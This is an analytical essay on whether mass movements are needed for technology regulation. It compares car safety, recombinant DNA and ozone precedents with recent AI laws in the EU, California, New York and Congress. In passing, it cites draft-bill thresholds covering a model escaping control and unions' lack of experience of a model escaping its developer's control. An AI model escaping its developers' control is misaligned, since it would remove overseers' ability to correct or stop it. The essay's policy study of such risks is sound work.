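By the mid-1960s, almost 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads. Car manufacturers did not ask for regulation, and they and most officials blamed drivers. Doctors and crash researchers had shown that better design, such as seat belts or a steering column that would not impale the driver, could save people in a collision. As with the 1938 drug law, specialists had a remedy before politicians were ready to use it.

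In July 1965 a Senate subcommittee under Abraham Ribicoff questioned executives of General Motors (GM). They admitted that the company had made a profit of $1.7 billion the previous year and spent about $1.25 million on safety research. That November Ralph Nader, a young lawyer advising the subcommittee, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused manufacturers of knowingly selling dangerous cars.

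GM hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and they asked his acquaintances about his politics and sexuality. When the press found out, Ribicoff summoned the company's president, who apologised on television in March 1966. The Senate passed a safety bill 76 to 0 in June, and President Johnson signed the final law in September.

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act let the government set compulsory standards for every new car. This was again third-level regulation, imposing costs on a few of the country's most powerful companies to benefit nearly everybody. It fits Wilson's entrepreneurial politics, with Nader and Ribicoff as the entrepreneurs, but Olson's theory would not have predicted it. Most of the consumer groups associated with Nader formed later, and he funded some of their work with the money GM paid to settle his lawsuit.

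The case is therefore strong evidence against the strict claim as a general rule about technology. It is less useful as a plan because it depended on GM's foolishness. The company made itself look like a bully in what had been a technical dispute, and manufacturers could no longer oppose a law outright, though they did keep criminal penalties out of it.

The law survived, although the public did not always support it. The government effectively required most new 1974 cars to have a device that stopped them from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement within the year. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts. Insurance companies sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court found the cancellation unlawful. The insurers were rich and paid for other people's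 accidents, which suggests that a safety law may not need a mass movement if someone else loses money when it fails.

AI has plenty of critics like Nader, but car safety was easier to measure. Deaths were common, and researchers could test a new design by crashing a car with a dummy inside. A test of an AI system may miss dangerous behaviour that appears only after release.

### Recombinant DNA: scientists who stopped first

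In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a virus might escape and cause cancer. Nobody had been hurt, and nobody knew how large the danger was.

In July 1974 a group of prominent biologists led by Paul Berg called for a voluntary halt to the riskiest experiments, and researchers appear to have observed it. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that work could resume with precautions that matched the likely danger. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976 and banned several kinds of experiment.

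The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research look like the best precedent for experts who want to restrain a technology before it causes harm. But the guidelines bound only NIH-funded researchers, and companies complied voluntarily. Some scientists also wanted to regulate themselves to keep politicians from doing it.

Public pressure appeared soon afterwards. When Harvard planned a new laboratory in 1976, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own temporary halt. It then set up a review board of ordinary citizens and passed a local law the following year. Congress considered several bills, but scientists lobbied against them and none passed. The NIH relaxed its guidelines from 1978, as experiments continued without the expected accidents. A regulator ought to relax a rule when the danger looks smaller than it feared, even if an opponent could call the NIH's change the weakening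 that the durability claim predicts.

Asilomar worked because the attendees did most of the research and relied on the same funder. Almost no industry existed to object, since Genentech, the first major company built on the technique, was founded only in 1976. Harrison draws a similar lesson from a Harvard experiment planned in Sweden to test equipment for cooling the planet with reflective particles. The researchers put it on hold about a month after environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people, objected. Universities are probably easier to influence than corporations, so Harrison suggests that the best time for AI protests may have been the 2010s, when universities still did much of the leading research.

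### The ozone treaty and the boycott that came before it

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC use by the end of the century, and in 1990 they agreed to phase it out completely.

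The usual account credits scientists and diplomats with protecting the ozone layer, and this is mostly right for the Montreal Protocol itself. British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the treaty in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. Few people were marching about ozone loss at the time.

But the American public had acted a decade earlier. After the 1974 warning, environmental groups asked the government to ban CFCs in spray cans, and many people stopped buying the sprays. The manufacturer S. C. Johnson stopped using CFCs in 1975, Oregon passed a ban, and in 1978 federal agencies prohibited most CFC sprays. American companies then had a reason to want the same limits on their European competitors.

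In 1986 the main American CFC industry group accepted the idea of international limits, and DuPont, the largest producer, said it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. DuPont could therefore expect new sales from a treaty as well as losses. The Montreal Protocol also restricted CFC trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join.

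Harrison estimates that protest and consumer campaigns added 5 to 25 percentage points to the chance of national bans in the late 1970s, but 1 to 10 points to the chance of stricter international rules from 1990. These estimates seem about right, although the second may leave out some of the first campaign's effect, because the American ban helped change what American companies wanted in 1987. The case doesn't support the strict claim well, since a boycott of spray cans was not a demand for a worldwide treaty. It also doesn't show that experts could have succeeded if the public had ignored them from the start.

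### Which differences matter for AI

| Case | Was the harm visible? | Did mass organisation come first? | Was there a disaster or scandal? | Did part of the industry want the rule? | Did the rule last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European halt on GM crops, from the late 1990s | No | Not before the 1990 approval rules, but before the 1999 halt | Yes, though mad cow disease was unrelated | Supermarkets did, seed companies did not | Approvals resumed, but farmers still grow very little |
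| Limits on nuclear power | Mostly no before 1979 | Yes | Three Mile Island, then Chernobyl and Fukushima | Little sign of it | Yes in Germany, no in Sweden |
| US Air Commerce Act, 1926 | Yes | No | An airship crash, which probably only sped it up | Yes | Yes, and Congress strengthened it |
| US car safety law, 1966 | Yes, though people blamed drivers | No | GM's investigation of Nader | No, until a law seemed inevitable | Yes, with some reversals |
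| US recombinant DNA guidelines, 1976 | No | No | No | There was almost no industry yet | Yes, but much looser from 1978 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Not to the public | A consumer campaign, a decade earlier | The ozone hole | Yes, by 1986 | Yes, and governments strengthened it |

Visible harm seems to matter less than one might expect. GM crops, recombinant DNA and CFCs were all restricted even though there were no identifiable victims. But a satellite could measure the damage to the ozone layer, and people could avoid the supposed danger of GM crops whenever they shopped. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* points out that warming is objectively measurable in a way that AI's capabilities and risks are not.

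Substitutes probably matter more. Governments could phase out CFCs because refrigerators would still work without them, and Europeans who refused GM soya could eat ordinary soya. According to *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, safe AI is unlikely ever to beat unsafe AI on price and performance, the way solar power now often beats coal. A ban on training more powerful systems would let people keep the ones they already use, so the public might lose fairly little at first. But developers would lose the products they expect to sell next, and they would have no replacement to sell, as DuPont did with its new chemicals.

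Industry support made regulation much easier in aviation and helped to produce the ozone treaty. In both cases, companies expected the rules to help them sell more or sell new products. AI companies could see a similar benefit from audits and incident reports, which might reassure customers, but this seems less likely for a limit on what they may build. The car law shows that a government can impose strict rules on a hostile industry, though it helped that most of the remedies were cheap parts and companies could keep making cars.

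The biggest difference between AI and earlier technologies may be how far a country can protect itself by acting alone. When a country kept GM seed out of its fields or refused to build a reactor, its own citizens got most of the protection. A country that bans a dangerous AI system is still exposed to what other countries do with it. The closest precedent is the control of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as CFCs. A few countries made most of them and could put pressure on the rest. A few companies and countries also dominate frontier AI and the chips it needs, so the United States might be able to slow development for a while by itself. But some people believe that a country that kept developing AI after others stopped would gain a military advantage, which nobody believed about making CFCs.

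States sometimes give way to public pressure even on weapons. Harrison describes how a movement in Kazakhstan, led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov, forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests they had planned for 1989. But the government was weak by then and already had thousands of warheads. A government that thinks it is behind in AI would probably be much harder to move.

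## Which AI laws have followed organised pressure?

The European Union and several American states have passed binding AI rules, even though a government that restricts frontier AI alone may gain little protection by doing so. Sponsors' names, letters and veto messages show who wanted these laws, but a name on a letter is weak evidence of mobilisation, because a union with 100,000 members can endorse a bill that hardly any of them have heard of.

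### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT. The draft regulated AI according to its use, with the heaviest duties for uses such as screening job applicants. It contained no duties for developers of general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, was one of the few organisations that asked for them early on. More than a hundred civil society groups signed a joint statement in November 2021, but they mostly wanted protection from discrimination and surveillance. The European Trade Union Confederation wanted a separate law on AI at work and didn't get one.

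ChatGPT made general-purpose models a central issue in the negotiations over the EU AI Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for binding duties on the models' developers. PauseAI's first protest in Brussels, held the month before, was far too small to explain the vote. Companies lobbied hard against such duties. OpenAI had told European officials in 2022 that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk. The start-ups Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, argued that strict rules would stop Europe from catching up. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties.

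The compromise negotiators reached in December kept the duties. Developers have to document their models, with some exemptions for open ones. The Act also presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses a "systemic risk". Developers of such models must test them, secure them and report serious incidents. Most of this is second-level regulation, but the Commission also has the third-level power to order a dangerous model off the market.

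Legislators and experts obtained these rules, helped by the sudden fame of one product. Organisations with large memberships had mainly asked for other things.

European industry then tried to postpone much of the Act. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission proposed a delay that November, and more than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions objected. The EU adopted the delay in 2026. Duties for high-risk uses, which were due that August, will now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The EU kept the main duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

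The rules that unions and civic groups cared about most were delayed, while the ones that experts had largely won survived. The durability claim would predict the opposite. This may be because the high-risk rules impose costs on thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers, whereas the general-purpose duties fall on a few companies, most of them American. The technical standards for high-risk systems were also late, which gave officials a reason to delay the rules even without lobbying.

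### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three advocacy organisations sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and the youth group now called Encode. Developers of models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The bill was on the third level because it would also have barred them from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, such as mass casualties.

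SB 1047 attracted support from well beyond the safety field. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies endorsed it, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in support. KQED reported that Samantha Gordon of the advocacy group TechEquity, who co-organised a working group of privacy, labour and human rights organisations, saw the bill's passage as important progress. But actors, who had spent four months on strike in 2023, did not strike for the bill, and Newsom could ignore their union's letter without consequence.

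OpenAI, Google, Meta and several large investors opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected in his veto message that the bill singled out the largest models, whether or not anybody used them in a risky setting, and might give the public a false sense of security. Linklaters, a law firm, notes that he signed 17 other AI bills, including ones on deepfakes and the protection of children and workers. He seems to have been willing to regulate AI, but not in the way the leading developers most opposed.

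Newsom then asked a group of academics what to do instead. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on these recommendations. SB 53 dropped the outside audits and the limit on releases. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* (2025) points out that the duties fall mostly on developers of very large models and not on businesses that use them.

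Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, this time with the Secure AI Project. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements, and several trade groups opposed the bill. Anthropic endorsed it in early September, and Newsom signed it on the 29th, exactly a year after his veto.

The AI safety movement had not grown much in that year. The bill had become much weaker, Newsom's own advisers had recommended its contents, and a leading developer supported it. Any of these could explain the signature better than public pressure does.

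Two weeks after signing SB 53, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7, a union-backed bill that restricted employers' use of automated decisions. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) count six major technology bills that he vetoed that autumn in *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. SB 7 failed even though California's unions have more than two million members, far more than Encode, which backed SB 53. However, SB 53 cost a few rich companies very little, while SB 7 would have applied to employers across the state.

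### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology trade groups and investors opposed it. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing most of the text with language from SB 53. More than 150 parents then signed a letter asking her to approve the Act unchanged.

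The parents mostly lost. Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to drop the limit on releases and reduce the fines. But the final version is still slightly tougher than California's SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas SB 53 usually allows 15 days, and it creates an office in New York's financial regulator to oversee them. The letter may have helped save these provisions, but the legislators who wrote the Act also had their own reasons to insist on them.

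Illinois's SB 315 (2026) is another transparency measure that OpenAI supported. By then, developers had little to lose by backing such a bill because they were already preparing to publish similar documents for California.

Officials also help these rules spread. Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026) reports that Virginia's governor ordered a state task force to ask AI companies for the confidential reports they give to New York under the RAISE Act and to the European AI Office. Virginia may therefore get some of the benefit of both laws without passing a similar law.

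### The vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. It passed by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for it, said afterwards she hadn't known about the AI clause and would have voted against the bill if she had.

Several groups attacked the clause over the next six weeks. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress, followed by 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump with a large podcast audience, and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, called it a gift to the technology companies. The Teamsters union and the AFL-CIO labour federation also opposed it. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media warned that it would block state laws on chatbots and social media. Encode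 and other AI safety advocates lobbied against it and helped organise joint letters.

These groups did not all influence the same people. Republicans held 53 of 100 Senate seats and Democrats opposed the clause, so four Republican votes were enough to remove it. Only a few Republicans, including Josh Hawley of Missouri, had publicly opposed it by late June. Ted Cruz, who was steering the clause, therefore needed the vote of Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices, and she had spent years on a federal bill for children's online safety.

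On 29 June Cruz and Blackburn agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and performers' likenesses. Critics pointed out that the new text would still have struck down any of those laws that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Bannon's allies and child-safety groups attacked the deal, and Blackburn abandoned it the next day. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, with Cruz in the majority.

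Far fewer senators had objected than the margin suggests. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, Cruz was going to lose, and his colleagues had no reason to go on record for an unpopular clause. The decisive pressure was probably whatever moved Blackburn and two or three others. If so, populist conservatives, child-safety groups and Republican governors mattered more than unions and safety advocates, whose closest allies were Democrats who already opposed the ban. The Teamsters may be a partial exception, because their president, Sean O'Brien, had courted Republicans and spoken at their 2024 convention. Safety advocates may also have done more than they got credit for by coordinating people who disagreed about almost everything else.

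Governors and attorneys general are part of the state, and they were defending their own powers, as Skocpol would expect of officials. The campaign also did not involve strikes or large marches. It is better evidence for the influence of a broad coalition of existing organisations than for that of a mass movement about AI. The coalition also only had to block a measure, which is easier than passing one. Still, Newsom signed SB 53 and Hochul signed the RAISE Act within six months of that vote, and both laws might have been unenforceable without it.

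### Later attempts to override state law

Supporters of a federal override tried again within months. Republican leaders considered attaching one to the annual defence bill in late 2025, then dropped it. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. It adds that the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026. In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's AI Act.

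The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, contested each of these moves. None of them was a statute, and EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law. But pressure can change a law without a court ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 Act, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new version, based mainly on giving notice, removed many safety and testing requirements. This is probably the clearest American example of a state weakening an AI law under pressure.

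Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it. CCIA argues that differing state rules are expensive, and its chief economist estimated that overriding them would leave the federal government about 600 billion dollars better off by 2035. About 561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, an estimate that depends on his assumptions about how much the laws slow adoption.

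In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for some federal rules, including audits of the largest developers. It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times (*Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

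The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced in July, is narrower. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and it would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. State rules on using AI and protecting children would remain in force.

*October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises draft legislation that Anthropic gave to a few congressional offices that month. The draft would require outside evaluators to assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model, but only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The draft would also override SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed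 a year earlier.

Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft could make it harder to block dangerous models than it is now. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company would revise the override and reconsider the thresholds. The insider strategy succeeded here, since a few critics with expertise and a public platform made one of the largest AI companies reconsider. But they could embarrass Anthropic only because it presents itself as unusually careful.

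The Democrats' victory in November changed the bargaining. On 19 November Trahan published an outline in which the FRONTIER Act would become a floor, a minimum standard that states could exceed. If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, for example, New York could still insist on 72 hours, which an ordinary override would prevent. The new version would also require companies to disclose AI systems that help to build their successors, and to submit to audits of those systems. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

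Three days later the National Governors Association asked Congress to let states protect consumers, workers and children while Washington handles national and international risks (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate on 1 December where the same division of responsibilities came up. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, thought the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks but rejected a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers of CCIA wanted one national standard and said overriding states was not an aim in itself. EPIC's director wanted Congress to match the strongest state laws.

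By early December, no federal statute had overridden state AI laws. Organised groups deserve some credit, but governors of both parties and a change of majority probably mattered at least as much.

### What California's unions won in 2026

After the veto of SB 7, California's unions tried again with a larger package. In February, *California Unions Lobby for Workplace AI Rules* (Oxford, 2026) described their campaign as heading for a high-stakes clash with business. The unions had more to bargain with this time because Newsom was leaving office in January 2027 and expected to run for president. Union leaders told him that their support would depend on what he did about AI. In early September they gathered in San Francisco to urge him to sign nine AI bills (CBS News, *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections*).

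Newsom signed seven of the nine bills and vetoed two, both about health care (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). One of the two was probably SB 903, which would have banned companies from offering psychotherapy through chatbots. Newsom thought it was too broad but invited a narrower version (National Law Review, *AI in Psychotherapy*).

On 30 September, the last day to act, he signed five union-backed bills on AI. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists them:

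- SB 947 stops employers from using AI to discipline or fire workers without human oversight.
- SB 951 makes employers say when AI has caused a mass layoff.
- AB 1331 bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms.
- AB 1883 bans AI tools that try to read workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems.
- AB 1979 keeps clinical decisions with licensed health professionals.

He had already signed others that month, including AB 1609, which lets customers reach a human representative within 15 minutes of asking. Two more protect jobs in state universities and schools. The federation lists eight AI bills, so at least one came from outside the package of nine.

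Legislative records leave little doubt that the federation wanted these laws. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026) names it as the source of SB 947, and the California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. A California State Assembly analysis records much the same sides on SB 951. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, said businesses had spent millions of dollars trying to defeat the bills. She has a reason to make the victory sound hard, but the Chamber's opposition is documented.

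The timing also supports the unions' account. Newsom vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act in 2025 and signed another bill with the same name a year later. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the federation, told Capitol Weekly that the politics of AI had changed in between, but so had the bill. The vetoed version covered hiring, evaluations and promotions, protected independent contractors, and usually required employers to warn workers before using the software. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the new law covers only discipline and dismissal. An employer that relies primarily on software to fire somebody must have a human corroborate the decision with other information and must give the worker written notice.

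SB 947 passed the Senate by 28 votes to 10 and the Assembly by 53 to 14, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The unions therefore only needed to change the governor's mind, and he would soon want their money and volunteers. They should not be expected to have the same influence over a governor with no further political ambitions.

The harms were also easy to describe. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for a hospital, has a hoarse voice, and software kept notifying her that she lacked empathy. AB 1883 deals with such software. Union members had no comparable experience to describe of a model escaping its developer's control.

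### The bills that OpenAI and Anthropic backed

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September, three weeks before the main union bills. The first sets up a system to certify independent organisations that evaluate AI, and the second creates a register of AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Gizmodo reported that OpenAI and Anthropic backed both bills. McNerney, who wrote SB 947 for the unions, also wrote SB 813.

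These bills are closer to frontier safety than anything in the union package, but they require less of the companies they affect. They regulate AI auditors and set no limits on the systems themselves. A register of auditors could become important if another law requires developers to hire an auditor. Until then, a developer gives up little by supporting the register, and an official certificate may reassure its customers. An early version of SB 813 would also have given certified companies some protection from lawsuits.

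Another law from the same month, SB 1119 (Adam's Law), shows that compulsory audits were politically possible. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have crisis protocols and parental controls and to undergo outside child-safety audits. The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and testified in Congress. As with the drug law of 1938, identifiable victims and bereaved parents seem to have made a stronger rule possible than experts had won on their own.

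The two sets of bills suggest that pressure and industry consent can each produce laws, but of different kinds. Unions beat organised business opposition and won limits on what employers may do, while the developers got safety laws that suited them. Nobody in California in 2026 tested whether a mass organisation could force a limit on frontier development that the developers did not want, because none made that its main demand.

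### Who supported and opposed each measure

| Measure | Main supporters | Main opponents | Level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | European Parliament, experts, some safety groups | Mistral, Aleph Alpha, OpenAI and, at first, three large governments | Second, plus a power to withdraw models | In force since 2025, largely kept in 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Safety groups, researchers, SAG-AFTRA | OpenAI, Google, Meta, investors, senior Democrats | Second and third | Vetoed in 2024 |
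| California SB 53 | Safety groups, Anthropic | Trade groups | Second | Signed in 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety groups, parents | Trade groups, investors | Third when passed, second when signed | Signed in 2025 after amendments |
| Illinois SB 315 | OpenAI, among others | Unclear | Second | A 2026 measure similar in aim to SB 53 |
| Federal ban on state AI laws | Ted Cruz, AI companies and investors | State officials, populist conservatives, child-safety groups, unions, safety groups | Would have blocked state rules | Removed by 99 votes to 1 in 2025 |
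| California's nine union-backed bills | Unions | California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups | Mostly limits on using AI, not on developing it | Seven signed and two vetoed in 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Unclear | Groundwork for the second | Signed in 2026 |

The strict claim is false for second-level regulation, since the EU's duties on developers and SB 53 both became law without a mass movement demanding them. The claim fits the third level better. Governors in California and New York removed or vetoed limits on releasing frontier models, and no mass movement was fighting for those limits. The EU's power to withdraw a model is a formal exception. But these are very few cases from about three years, and a government might still impose such limits after a serious accident.

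Evidence is mixed on whether organised pressure helps AI laws last. An organised coalition helped preserve the states' freedom to regulate in 2025, but Colorado weakened its law despite organised criticism. In Europe, unions and civic groups could not stop rules they valued from being delayed, yet the duties on general-purpose models survived without mass support. The number of companies a rule hurts seems to predict its survival at least as well as the number of people defending it.

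The contribution claim looks strongest, mainly because of the union package. A governor rejected a broad bill, unions made their future support depend on his next decision, and he signed a narrower bill despite business objections. This sequence is almost as clear as that of the West Virginia miners' strike. But the unions used their influence to restrict firing and surveillance, not the development of frontier models.

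## Do unions, civic groups and safety advocates want the same rules?

California's unions used their influence in 2026 to restrict what employers may do with AI, while safety advocates mostly want to restrict the companies that build it. A coalition would have more votes and money than either group alone, but it might win a law that protects workers and does nothing about the most dangerous systems.

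### What each group asks for

The AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 American unions with nearly 15 million workers, starts the *Introduction* to its AI principles with collective bargaining. It says employers should negotiate with unions before they bring in AI, and workers who lose their jobs to it should get notice, income support and retraining. It also wants limits on surveillance and a right to appeal to a human when software decides someone's pay, discipline or dismissal. Other principles cover copyright, discrimination and government purchases. None of the principles mentions biological weapons, loss of control over AI or limits on training more powerful models.

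Safety-advocacy groups concentrate on frontier developers. Their demands range from the audits and release limits in California's SB 1047 to PauseAI's proposed treaty.

People who oppose a local data centre mostly object to higher electricity bills, noise and water use. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a national bill with broader aims. It would pause data centre construction until national safeguards protect workers, consumers, communities, privacy, civil rights and the environment, according to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*.

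| Rule | AFL-CIO | Safety-advocacy groups | Data-centre opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on surveillance and automated dismissal | A central demand | Not a priority | Part of the wider aims of the national bill |
| Testing | Yes, before and during use | Yes, especially for catastrophic risks | Not a priority |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Not a priority |
| Liability for harm | Yes | Often | Mostly for local damage |
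| Limits on frontier models | Not in its principles | The main demand of some groups | Only indirectly, through computing power |
| A pause on data-centre construction | Its president opposes one | Not a shared demand | The main demand |

### How far the shared demands would reduce catastrophic risk

Whistleblower protection is probably the rule that unions, civic groups and safety advocates could most easily agree on. The AFL-CIO wants it for anyone who reports harm or misuse of AI at work, which could cover both a nurse who reports faulty hospital software and an engineer whose company has hidden a failed safety test. California's SB 53 is narrower. It protects staff at frontier developers who work on critical safety risks, so it wouldn't help the nurse.

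The groups agree less on testing than they seem to. The AFL-CIO wants tests before and during use, to prevent harm to workers and the public. A hospital could meet that requirement by checking its scheduling software for errors. But the Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased model, so a duty to test AI before an employer uses it would have applied too late to prevent the breach.

The AFL-CIO's principles don't include a requirement for outside auditors. Parents' groups are closer to safety advocates on this, since California's new law on companion chatbots requires outside audits for child safety. An auditing firm that starts with chatbots might later examine frontier models, although checking parental controls is very different from testing whether a model can help somebody make a weapon.

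Unions and safety groups also want companies to pay for the harm they cause. Liability should work best for harm that is common and that companies can afford to compensate. If a developer worth $100 billion causes a disaster that costs $1 trillion, it can pay for at most a tenth of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Safety advocates would still need rules that apply before anyone gets hurt.

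### What the AFL-CIO's survey measured

David Binder Research surveyed American voters for the AFL-CIO in April 2026. People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI* reports a sample of 1,164 registered voters, including extra interviews to bring the number of union members to 364, and a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Digital Watch's *Workers demand human oversight as AI reshapes workplaces in USA* reports a sample of 1,588. The smaller figure fits the reported margin better, because a random sample of 1,588 would have a margin of about 2.5 points.

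In the AFL-CIO's *New Polling*, 95% of respondents wanted a human to make the final decision on matters affecting a worker's employment. 94% said workers should know if AI is monitoring them, but only 7% of employed respondents said their employer had told them about such monitoring.

The press release also emphasises that people trust unions on AI more than either party. But only 38% view unions positively on this issue, according to People's World, compared with 17% for the Democrats, 10% for the Republicans and 6% for employers.

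The federation was testing its own programme, and respondents could agree with every protection without giving anything up. The results it publicised mainly concern work and privacy, so they are poor evidence that workers would support limits on frontier models. They do suggest that unions could persuade people who distrust politicians, if union leaders decided to campaign on catastrophic risk.

### How politicians in 33 parliaments talk about AI and work

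In *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), Juliana Chueri and Petter Törnberg studied how political parties have responded to AI's effects on workers. They collected about 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, then searched for words about AI and automation in many languages, which left 19,411. A language model, which was not given the speakers' parties, picked out the 5,317 speeches that connected AI with work. It also recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity, and what the speaker wanted to do about it. A human coder checked 538 speeches and agreed with the model in 97.8% of cases on whether a speech was about AI and work.

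Politicians mostly wanted to speed up AI. Of the responses they proposed, 55.2% would help adoption and investment, 21.8% would regulate or restrict AI, 20.6% would provide training, and only 2.3% would compensate workers who lose out.

Parties disagreed most about whether AI was a threat. The radical left called AI a threat to work in about nine in ten of its speeches that expressed a clear view. Conservatives, liberals, Christian democrats and the radical right called it an opportunity in roughly 80% to 86% of theirs. Social democrats described AI as a threat and as an opportunity about equally often but leaned towards adoption, while greens split evenly between adoption and regulation.

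This is discouraging for a coalition that hopes the parties unions usually support will pass limits. Its most reliable allies in parliament are on the radical left, which seldom leads a government. Parties in government also leaned more towards adoption than opposition parties did, though Chueri and Törnberg do not claim that taking office causes a party to change its position.

The radical right's enthusiasm is surprising because workers whose jobs are at risk from automation are more likely to vote for radical right parties. American populists such as Steve Bannon, who helped defeat the ban on state AI laws in 2025, may be unusual.

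The study leaves out speeches about AI that don't mention work, so it would miss a conservative who wants limits on frontier AI for national security reasons. It also ends before the incidents of summer 2026. Politicians still rarely discuss AI in connection with work. Based on the study's figures, about one speech in 175 did so in early 2026, up from one in 525 in 2023.

### Why unions disagree about data centres

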